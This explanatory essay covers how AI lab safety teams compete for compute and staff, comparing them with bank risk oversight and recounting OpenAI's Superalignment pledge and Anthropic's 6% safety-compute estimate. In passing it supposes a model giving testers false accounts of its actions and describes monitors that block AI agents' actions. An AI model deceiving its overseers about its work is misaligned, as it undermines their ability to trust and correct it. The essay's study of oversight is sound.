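# How safety teams inside AI labs win or lose compute and headcount

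## What an oversight function is and what it competes for

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, employ safety teams alongside the staff who train and sell those models. A safety team studies how to make a model behave as its developers intend, tests whether it could help someone do serious damage, builds protections against misuse, and monitors what happens once customers have it. Some of this work can delay or stop a launch, and all of it takes people and a great deal of computing. A handful of executives at the top of the lab decide how many chips and staff positions the safety team gets, and they are also responsible for delivering the product that the team may slow down.

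Banks, drug makers and aerospace organisations have faced the same question for much longer than AI labs. Each has at least one oversight function, a unit whose job is to find, limit or stop harm from what the rest of the organisation does, such as risk management in a bank or quality control in a drug company. An AI safety team is also an oversight function, though not a neat fit. Accountants class all of these units as cost centres because they spend money and bring in no revenue of their own. Capability research, which aims to make models more able, is a cost centre too, but the head of a capability team can point to the next model and the customers who will pay for it.

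### Compute, and why it runs short

Compute is processing capacity on AI chips, measured in chip-hours or as a share of a company's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each lab could use at the end of 2025, in equivalents of the H100, a common Nvidia chip. The median estimates are about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind and 1.2 million for Anthropic, all with wide margins. DeepMind's range is 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

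Labs use their chips for research and training (R&D compute) and for serving customers (inference). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, and that R&D had a larger share in 2024. It also estimates that most of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute went to research and experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. Safety work uses both kinds of compute. A researcher who trains a batch of small models to test an idea about deception uses R&D compute, while a filter that screens every customer request uses inference compute. So a promise of compute, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% to one safety team, is hard to interpret without knowing which chips it covers.

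The sums are large even compared with the labs' revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference. Epoch worked from press reports of company projections and calls the result somewhat speculative. Firmer numbers come from the company's stock-market filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent that $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, about 55% of its $16.286 billion revenue for the period. None of these figures separates out safety work.

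A company that spends this much can still be short of chips, partly because of constraints outside the labs. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, on "a few suppliers of a few key components". The usual example is high-bandwidth memory, which Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix make. OpenAI and Anthropic also own very little of their hardware, so they depend on what cloud companies have already built.

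Customers then take much of the new computing capacity. Google designs its own AI chips, known as TPUs, and still cannot meet demand for them. Its cloud business has a backlog of more than $460 billion in contracted work, nearly double the figure a quarter earlier, according to The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The veteran AI researcher Oren Etzioni tells Bloomberg that "every TPU has three suitors", and a speculative research project competes poorly with a paying customer. Researchers' own demand worsens the shortage, since an idea that looks good on a small model needs a test on a large one before anyone will trust it.

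The compute shortage has also hurt many researchers who don't work on safety. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher quoted in The Star, said that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the best-known researchers in the field. Less than two years later, according to the article, he told one of his teams that Google had cut its compute in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. A safety team may therefore lose chips because the lab has contempt for its work or because chips are scarce for everyone, and the cut alone doesn't show which.

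Some evidence suggests that not all AI developers are short of compute. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers' accounts suggesting that some developers signed up for more servers than they now need. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. But spare capacity helps a safety team less than one might hope, because a lab that can rent out idle chips forgoes that income when an executive gives them to the team.

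### Headcount

Headcount is the number of posts that management has approved for a team, which may be more than the number of people on it. If a team has thirty approved posts and twenty-two staff, management can cancel the eight vacancies without dismissing anyone, and outsiders will probably never hear of it.

A position at an AI lab is of little use without compute. Epoch AI compared the costs of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of that year. Both spent between $2.50 and $3 on research compute for each dollar they spent on staff. These companies are smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, and their ratios may not carry over exactly, but a lab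 could clearly double its safety staff and still leave them with very little compute for experiments.

Managers know how much computing power matters to the people they want to keep. Anna Goldie told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Star, that DeepMind offered her more of it to stay when she was preparing to leave and start a company. She left anyway, and says she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

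### The three lines in a bank

Large organisations commonly describe oversight with the three-lines model, which divides responsibility for risk. The first line runs the business and manages the risks that come with it. The second line sets limits for the risk-takers and checks on them without running their units. The third line, internal audit, examines the other two and reports to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors kept this structure when it revised its statement of the model in July 2026 (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

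On a bank's corporate bond desk, the traders are the first line. They take risk to make money, within limits on, for example, how much the desk would lose if investors turned wary of corporate debt. A trading-desk standard published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) requires senior management to review those limits at least once a year.

The second line is a risk control unit outside the desk. Its duties appear in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, the international standard for banks that use their own models to work out how much capital to hold against trading losses. The unit must be independent of the traders and should report directly to senior management. Every day it compares the desk's exposure with the desk's limits and reports the result to managers who have the authority to make a trader cut a position. At least once a year, internal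 or outside auditors review the work of both the traders and the risk control unit.

The model is widely used. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors in which 75% said their organisation followed it. Schuett looked for good studies of whether the model reduces harm and found none, only some research on internal audit alone. For example, a survey of 37 audit heads at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. Critics of the model say that risk staff are often too close to the people who make the profits and absorb their attitudes. They add that risk staff may lack the expertise to argue with a trader and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

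### Where an AI lab fits and where it does not

The main kinds of safety work in a lab map onto the model roughly as follows.

| Work | What the staff do | Nearest line |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Look for ways to train models that reliably pursue the aims their developers intend | First, since the results go into the model |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Measure whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid | Second, if the testers answer to someone other than the model's builders |
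| Safeguards | Build the filters, refusals and account checks that block misuse | First, since these are parts of the product |
| Monitoring | Search live use, including the lab's own AI agents, for misuse and unexpected behaviour | Second, and close to the bank's daily report |
| Security | Keep outsiders and insiders from stealing or tampering with the model | First for engineers who run the controls, second for those who set the rules and check |

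Nothing in the table belongs to the third line. When Schuett surveyed the field in 2022, medium-sized labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind usually had neither a dedicated risk management team nor an internal audit team. The big technology companies had both, but those teams mostly worried about lawsuits and reputation. The labs are much larger now, so this describes how they started better than how they operate today.

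The table also makes the work look easier to separate than it is. Schuett observes that a company's lawyers count as first line if they are responsible for making the company comply, and as second line if they only advise. By the same test, a safety team can change lines during one project, when the same engineers build a filter and later advise on whether it is good enough to launch with. The bank standard forbids this arrangement for trading models, which a unit separate from the designers has to validate. Schuett thinks that technical safety teams rarely see themselves as risk managers, and that companies should arguably avoid giving them second-line duties.

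A deeper difficulty is that much of the checking has no settled method. Every quarter, under the Basel standard, a bank's risk controllers compare the losses their model predicted with the losses the desk actually made. Nobody has a comparable record of AI models deceiving their developers or helping to cause a mass-casualty attack. Lab safety teams have to invent the tests, find out whether the tests measure anything, and often invent the remedy too. This makes them researchers as well as checkers, so they want the same scientists and experimental chips as the capability teams, and they have to persuade the same executives that an unproven idea deserves a large run.

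That contest favors work that could improve the next model. Dai told Bloomberg that Google researchers who want more compute often turn to short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, the company's flagship model. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023 and now works on understanding the inner workings of models, said that researchers who stay off the priority project get no chips. Neither man was talking about safety teams in particular, but the same pressure presumably applies to them. Alignment research that makes the next model more pleasant to use should get compute more easily than a five-year project on how to detect hidden aims in a model, however important that project is.

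A bank's risk controller needs colleagues, data and access, but she does not need the trader's capital. A lab's safety team, however, needs compute, which the teams it checks are short of. Every chip-hour it uses for a test is one that a training run or a customer does not get. Independence on the organisation chart therefore solves less for a lab than for a bank. A safety team could report straight to the board and still wait for chips behind the people whose model it is supposed to examine.

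### Why compare labs with banks, drug makers and aerospace

Like AI labs, these industries have worst failures that are rare and extremely damaging, and between failures they face steady commercial pressure to spend less on prevention. They have faced that pressure for decades, and accident inquiries, enforcement files and court cases record what a risk or quality department asked for, what it got and what happened next, while almost no comparable records exist for AI labs.

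The comparison has two general limits, and the first is standards. A bank supervisor, a drug inspector or an aviation authority can check a company's practice against a long written specification. The closest thing for advanced AI is the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice, which borrows heavily from the three lines. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) quotes its requirement that companies assign responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. But the code is looser than its banking counterpart in important places. According to ASIS International, a security professionals' association, it gives duties to internal and external auditors only "if available". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, though they have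 to set the criteria in advance so that they cannot loosen them just before a launch.

The second limit is the licensing regulator. A bank needs its supervisor's approval to use its own models to set its trading capital, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision makes approval conditional on, among other things, enough skilled staff in trading, risk control and audit. Supervisors can withdraw the permission from a single desk, which then has to use the regulators' standard formula. So a bank executive who wants to shrink the risk department has to consider that the supervisor checks its staffing and can withdraw a permission the traders value. For the most part, executives at AI labs don't face this kind of outside check.

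## How AI labs divide compute, and how OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its share

AI labs decide in their own budget rounds how much compute their safety teams get, and no licensing regulator checks whether it is enough. Executives at OpenAI and Google have described parts of this process in interviews, and former employees have described others. The best-known case of a safety team losing out is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 with a public promise of compute and closed ten months later.

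### The budget round and the requests in between

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) describes how OpenAI divided compute in 2023 and 2024, drawing on about half a dozen people who knew Superalignment's work. Teams asked for the chips they wanted, and the company's leaders gave each team a compute budget, which they reassessed every three months. When a new project came up between budget meetings, researchers could apply for "flex" compute, extra capacity on top of the budget. Senior executives approved or rejected these requests.

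Flex requests matter a good deal in research because teams can't budget for surprises. Suppose a safety team receives enough chips in January to train twenty small models, and in February one of them starts giving its testers false accounts of what it did. The team will want to test whether a larger model does the same, but it didn't request chips for that. Flex compute would let it start that week instead of waiting until April, when the experiment would compete with everything else people have thought of since. Capability teams run into surprises too, but a team with a large compute budget can make room by postponing one of its own experiments, which is often impossible for a team with a small one.

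At OpenAI in late 2025, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, ranked the competing claims on compute. In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Chen says that the two of them review every project at the company every one to two months. They keep a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, from a research staff of about 500, and try to understand each project as well as they can before ranking them all. Chen sees how he allocates chips as one way to tell staff what the priorities are.

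Even if the two of them spent a full forty-hour week on the exercise, each project would get eight minutes. They presumably rely on what team leaders tell them and on what they already believe about a line of research, and the researchers know this. Chen says people get "very creative" with the "backroom deals" they try to make to get chips.

His main criterion is the core roadmap, the handful of results that he and Pachocki think will move the research programme forward. Everything else has to be "clearly number two", and the hardest decisions are about projects "that we just can't fund right now". Chen says OpenAI spends more compute on exploring for new methods than on training the models it releases, which fits Epoch AI's estimate for 2024. His example is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI backed that idea more than two years before the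 interview, when the existing training methods were working well and few people saw the need for another. A project with a distant and unproven goal can apparently survive if the people ranking projects believe in it.

In a 2026 podcast, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, discussed how the company divides its chips. According to Chiang's summary, *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, OpenAI deliberately reserves a very large share of its compute for the most scalable approaches to general intelligence, even when that isn't the most efficient use of the chips at the time. This is close to a protected budget, though the people who set it aside could presumably take it back. OpenAI's leaders seem to understand that ordinary allocation rounds squeeze out long-range work, and they keep this reserve to prevent that in capability research. The 20% pledge to Superalignment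 looked like the same kind of reserve for safety.

Executives can also reallocate resources outside the budget cycle when they think something is urgent. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says the company is so short of compute in 2026 that "you've got to really prune". It cancelled Sora, its video generator, because it could not make entertainment a priority. He also says that OpenAI moved 25% of its production engineers onto securing its own systems, although that was a shift of staff rather than compute.

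### Google's credit market and what replaced it

Google once gave researchers more say in how compute was divided. According to The Star, each researcher at Google Brain, one of the company's two AI labs until 2023, received credits to spend on chips, at a price that rose and fell with demand. Anna Goldie, the researcher who later turned down DeepMind's offer of more compute, remembers people pooling their credits and running jobs on the shares of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. An unfashionable project could go ahead with the support of a few colleagues, without an executive's approval. The system suited a time when, according to former employees, models were small enough that a meaningful experiment didn't take many chips.

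In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, which had a more top-down structure. Individual researchers can still draw on a common pool of chips, but Andrew Dai, the former Google researcher, says the pool runs short whenever the company trains a large model. A research team that wants a big run has to persuade people much higher up. The online publication ARPU reports that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, spends an hour every week reviewing which teams and projects use which chips. Pichai told the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2026 that he thinks more than ever about how to allocate capital because of Google's TPU chips, which even Waymo, the company's robotaxi business, needs.

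When allocating resources, Pichai's first concern, as The Star quotes him, is that DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models, "because it's a foundation for everything we do". For long-term bets, he told Cheeky Pint, he asks what the project might be worth in five or ten years and whether the team is hitting its technical goals along the way. For quantum computing, the goal is a large, stable, error-corrected unit of quantum memory by a given date. For Waymo, he followed the safety and reliability of the driving software, and Google raised its investment two or three years ago while others were backing off.

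Some safety teams could do well under that test. A team that builds filters, for example, can report what proportion of attacks the filters catch and show that figure improving. But there is no agreed way to measure whether a model has hidden aims, so a team studying that question can't show the same kind of progress. Pichai also thinks of long-term value partly as the size of a future market, which is hard to estimate for work that prevents disasters.

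A list of refused requests would probably understate how much work a lab turns away. In the summer of 2025, Dai photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell, and he wanted to work on the problem. After talking to colleagues, he concluded he would never get enough compute for it at Google, so he left and started a company. Safety researchers presumably drop ideas for the same reason, and no budget document records them.

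Executives can misjudge capability research as well as safety research. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini, thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training run. He and a colleague believed that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, was the next frontier. They left in 2024 to start their own company, and the big labs have since made reinforcement learning central to their work.

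### Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024

Superalignment's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, who was a cofounder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a member of its board, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there. OpenAI gave them four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no solution for preventing such a system from "going rogue", and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

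OpenAI promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It described the new team as its "chief basic research bet" on that problem and said that it expected many other teams to contribute. People at the time generally understood this as a more definite promise, made to the team itself. In an opinion piece in The Information that same month, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, Shapira wrote that OpenAI would dedicate 20% of its compute to its superalignment team.

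Everyone Kahn spoke to said the Superalignment team never received anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller allocation through the regular quarterly budget, and the company's leaders routinely refused its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

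Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they don't say how often OpenAI refused other teams' flex requests. If it refused nearly everyone, its refusals to Superalignment show scarcity more than disregard. But Superalignment was the only team with a public promise behind its requests, and it was still far below the promised level when it asked for more.

In December 2023, the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a machine smarter than they are. But one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

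In April 2026, the *New Yorker* published an investigation of OpenAI and Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that included an estimate of the team's share of compute. According to Tech Brew's account of the investigation, the team got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that the investigation draws on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei. Both men left OpenAI and founded their own AI companies, and they have reasons to think badly of their old employer. Still, the estimate agrees with what Kahn's sources had said two years earlier, when most of them had jobs or shares to lose by talking.

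The age of a team's hardware matters nearly as much as its percentage share. An older chip does less work in an hour and usually has less memory, so a team with only old chips may struggle to run the largest recent models. Counting chips would then overstate the team's share of compute.

### The loss of a sponsor

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled, Sutskever wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part in it, Altman came back, and Sutskever left the board. He never returned to work, though he did not formally leave the company until May 2024. According to some reports, he still led Superalignment from a distance during that time, but Kahn's sources say he had no role in it and no access to its work.

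They also described him as the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. Five of them said the shortage grew worse after the board crisis. One disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

The dissenter has a point, because if the team never came close to 20%, it was also far below 20% while Sutskever, one of its leaders, was a cofounder, the chief scientist and a board member. That period, July to November 2023, covered only one or two quarterly budgets, so the sources who saw a decline had little to compare it with. Most likely, the team was already short of compute and Sutskever's absence made the shortage worse.

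Researchers at other labs need patrons too. The Star reports that access to compute at Google DeepMind influences which leaders people align themselves with. A capability team that loses its patron can look for another among the executives, usually several, who want the next model to do well. Superalignment was preparing for machines that did not exist yet, and its most powerful supporter had just tried to remove the chief executive. It is hard to see who else in senior management would have wanted to risk their own standing to support its requests.

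In mid-May 2024 Sutskever's departure became public, and Leike resigned within days. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Fortune (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research. OpenAI has now closed most of its safety teams, according to Tech Brew.

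### What OpenAI says it promised

Altman and Brockman replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him, said that safety work had to rise "to match the stakes of each new model", and described an approach with more testing of models in development and less theorising about future ones. That position is scientifically respectable, and someone who holds it could turn down Superalignment's larger experiments in good faith, believing OpenAI would learn more by using the same chips to test the model it was about to release. But a four-year pledge is only worth making if the company keeps it when executives would rather use the chips for something else.

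Later in 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its 20% commitment. The company replied that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It said the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. Altman posted the same thing on X.

The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI said in July 2023 that other teams would contribute. It offers much less support for the change of purpose. Superintelligence alignment is one research problem, whereas "AI safety" can include misuse filters, account monitoring and the tests a company runs before any launch. Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment" with Astra, a 2026 model and the first OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 chips,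 but he gave no figure. If such work counts, OpenAI could meet a target based on its much smaller 2023 capacity without ever having given Superalignment more compute.

Altman may define safety work even more broadly. According to Tech Brew's account of the *New Yorker* investigation, he said that his "vibes" don't match much of traditional AI safety, and that OpenAI would continue to do safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

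### Four gaps in the pledge

Companies seldom put numbers in their safety promises. OpenAI's promise of compute to the Superalignment team specified a percentage, a starting date and a term of years, but it gave the team almost nothing it could insist on.

The 20% was a share of the "compute we've secured to date", which might mean only the chips that OpenAI was running in July 2023 or might also include chips it had ordered but not yet received. It is also unclear whether the phrase covers the chips that served customers. One of Kahn's sources said there were never clear metrics for working out the 20%. If OpenAI had promised a specific number of chip-hours on a specific type of chip, the team could have checked its budget against that promise.

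The same source listed three ways to read the timing of the compute commitment, and the team never learned which one OpenAI meant. The team might get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year adding up to 20%, or 1% to 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk of the compute in the fourth. The *New Yorker*'s figure of 1% to 2% would clearly breach the first version and fall well short of the second. Under the third, the team was on schedule when OpenAI closed it. The four years don't end until July 2027, so on the most generous reading the company still has time.

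McGrew and Murati were responsible for all of OpenAI's research and technology, so every chip they gave to Superalignment came from other work they oversaw. Nobody outside that chain of command was assigned to make sure the team received the compute. The closest thing to an independent channel was Sutskever's board seat, which he had because he was a cofounder. When he lost the seat, OpenAI had no rule that passed the channel on to Leike.

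A team that was refused compute could appeal to the executives who had refused it, or its members could leave and complain. OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company. They stood to lose shares they had already earned if they broke the agreement or, according to Kahn, if they refused to sign it. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Leike spoke out anyway, but he had already resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team instead of making up the shortfall in its budget.

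## How much compute safety work gets and how outsiders could check

OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to one safety problem but didn't say how that share would be measured. In 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July. No other leading lab appears to have released a comparable figure, so outsiders have to rely mostly on this one-week estimate to judge how much compute safety work gets.

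### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs measure three things: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the compute goes. It came out on 17 September, days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Rivals would join a slowdown only if they could check on each other, and Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

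According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic describes 6% as a conservative estimate because it excludes any work that improves both safety and capability. It also excludes the compute that runs the company's safety classifiers, which are automatic filters for misuse.

The 6% figure measures compute spent on a kind of work, not a team's budget. It excludes the chip-hours a safety researcher spends on a training method that makes the model both better behaved and more useful, and presumably includes those a product engineer spends on a pure safety experiment. Anthropic's safety teams may therefore control rather more than 6% of R&D compute, or less, and readers can't tell which from the published figure.

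Two outlets disagree about what a second number from the same post, 12%, measures. IT之家 reports it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, the part that AI agents carry out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports it as AI-driven research's share of all R&D compute. The 12% measures safety work only if IT之家 is right, in which case safety gets twice the share of compute in Anthropic's AI-driven research that it gets in the lab's research overall. Both outlets agree on the 6%, so it is the safer figure to use.

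Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a share of chips is a poor measure of overall effort. Much of the work, such as writing test questions about dangerous pathogens or reading transcripts for signs of deception, doesn't need many chips. But Superalignment's more ambitious ideas reportedly did, and researchers who expect few chips will tend to pick projects that need few. A low share could therefore arise because the work needs little compute or because researchers don't expect to get more. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how much compute safety researchers asked for and how much they got, and no lab seems to publish that.

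One week is also a short period for measuring a share of compute that changes this much. Suppose a lab gives its safety researchers the same 6,000 chips all summer. During a big training run, research as a whole uses 100,000 chips, so safety's share is 6%. When the run ends, the lab moves half of the 100,000 to serving customers, and safety's share rises to 12% even though its researchers still have 6,000 chips. Safety work presumably has bursts too, when testers need to finish before a model launches. Google's squeeze on research in 2024 lasted about three months, so even a one-month measurement could mislead.

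The July measurement gives a rough sense of scale. Even if safety's usual share is twice what it was that week, work that Anthropic doesn't count as safety still takes almost nine-tenths of its R&D compute. The measurement also shows that a lab can produce such a number, and presumably could do so every month. Anthropic treats the measurements as prototypes. It accepts that comparing labs would require common methods and independent checks, and it plans to give embedded outside evaluators access to the data.

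### What the other labs have published

There appears to be no public figure for safety compute at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, either as a share of total compute or in dollars. Even DeepMind's total compute is uncertain.

OpenAI has said more but has published no accounts to support it. It told US senators in 2024 that it was upholding its 20% commitment, but gave no breakdown that would let them test the claim. The only estimate of what Superalignment received, 1% to 2% of compute, came from journalists. A separate 20% figure for OpenAI refers to the ongoing overhead of monitoring, not a share of research.

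OpenAI's 1% to 2% and Anthropic's 6% measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic is several times more generous. OpenAI's figure is the share of the company's compute that one team, Superalignment, got in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's is the share of research compute that went to all purely safety-related research in 2026. Some of the gap comes from using different totals. Epoch AI estimates that R&D took about 60% of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. If the split was similar in July 2026 (and it may well not have been), 6% of R&D compute was about 3.6% of the lab's total. That is still above Superalignment's reported share, but the OpenAI estimate leaves out compute used by the company's other safety staff.

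The other labs' silence suggests, though only weakly, that their shares are probably not impressive. A lab with a high share could use the number in recruiting and in dealing with governments, so it has a reason to publish. However, competitors could learn from a breakdown of compute how much a lab is putting into its next model, which gives executives a reason to keep it private however much compute safety work gets.

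Legally required accounts haven't so far shown how much compute safety work gets. Epoch AI's breakdown of the accounts that MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish has no safety category.

### Safety spending in Anthropic's stock-market filing

Anthropic's listing looked like a better opportunity for outsiders to check. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes it as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A reader might reasonably want to know what the company spends on that purpose.

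No separate figure for safety spending has turned up in coverage of Anthropic's S-1. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws ten main lessons from a close reading of the prospectus, and none includes such a figure. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company and was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports on the amended version a week later and also gives no safety figure. The prospectus is long, and it could contain a figure that neither writer thought worth mentioning. That would be odd for Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety constantly and was looking for signs of how seriously Anthropic takes it.

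Nolan reports that Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third. She also reports that $2 billion of charges came from a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Investors can see that cost, but apparently not what the company spent on making its models safe. American accounting rules require companies to report total research and development expense, but not to divide it by purpose.

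An outsider also can't work out safety's compute spending by applying 6% to the compute bill, because a share of chip-hours is not the same as a share of dollars. According to the filing, which Nolan quotes, compute that Anthropic buys under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. In the extreme case where every safety experiment ran on the cheaper long-term chips and all other research ran on short-term chips at twice the price, safety would account for 6% of the chip-hours but about 3% of the cost. The real difference is probably smaller, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether safety's share of the cost is above or below 6%.

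### One lab, several safety shares

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published a proposal for regular, audited disclosures of how AI companies use their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates the proposal with a made-up disclosure. The imaginary lab uses 64% of its compute for research that makes models more capable (capabilities R&D) and 4% for research with minimal effect on capability (non-capabilities R&D). Serving customers uses 19%, plus another 2% for customers whose exchanges are later used in training. Safeguard classifiers use 4%, and the remaining 7% is idle.

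In Dean and Larsen's example, non-capabilities research gets 4% of the lab's total compute. Capabilities and non-capabilities research together get 68%, so non-capabilities research gets 5.9% of research compute. A lab could truthfully report either 4% or 5.9%. The 5.9% is close to Anthropic's 6% but doesn't corroborate it, because Dean and Larsen weren't estimating any real lab's allocation.

Other defensible ways of counting move the figure much further:

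| What counts as safety, and out of what | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities research, out of all compute | 4 / 100 | 4.0% |
| Non-capabilities research, out of compute in use | 4 / 93 | 4.3% |
| Non-capabilities research, out of R&D compute | 4 / 68 | 5.9% |
| The same research plus safeguard classifiers, out of R&D and classifiers | 8 / 72 | 11.1% |
| Non-capabilities research plus a tenth of capabilities research that also helps safety, out of R&D compute | 10.4 / 68 | 15.3% |

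People will argue about the last row because plenty of research serves both safety and commercial aims. A method that gets a model to follow its instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. Superalignment's published experiments, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, would be hard to classify because getting good work out of a strong model with poor supervision is also commercially useful. Excluding such research could leave out some of the best-known work by safety teams, but including it could let a lab count almost any product improvement as safety work.

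Both Anthropic and the AI Futures Project chose the strict count. Dean and Larsen count research as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also helps safety. They do this because they want to slow AI development by moving compute away from capabilities research, and a loose definition would give companies a way around the limit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, openly defend the same bias. They would much rather count harmless work as capabilities research than leave out research that speeds up AI. This is sensible for their purpose, but numbers from such a system will tend to understate how much work helps safety.

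Westover and Sheffield would count some narrow product development, as well as safety work, as "non-capabilities." A lab with a large non-capabilities share might therefore be doing a lot of alignment research or a lot of product development.

Safeguards raise a different problem because their compute grows with product use. If a lab's customers double their use, the filters that screen their requests need roughly twice the chips, so a total that includes filters will rise sharply even in a year when safety researchers got no extra compute. Anthropic avoids this by leaving classifiers out of its 6% figure, but that also omits money the company spends to prevent harm.

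A lab could reasonably count monitoring its own AI agents as safety work or as an ordinary cost of running research, so two labs that do the same monitoring could report different safety shares. IT之家 reports that Anthropic checks its agents' actions before they take effect. In August 2026 the system analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system reviews what agents have already done, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and passes the 50 or so most urgent to people. This checking uses more compute as agents do more of the research.

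Safety's share of R&D compute also doesn't show whether its chips came from capability research or from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, if extra safety compute comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If it comes from capability research, they arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better models. Suppose the imaginary lab gives four more points of compute to safety research. Safety's share of R&D compute rises to 8/72, or 11.1%, if the points come from customers, and to 8/68, or 11.8%, if they come from capability research. An outsider who saw only the share could easily miss which of these two very different policies the lab had chosen.

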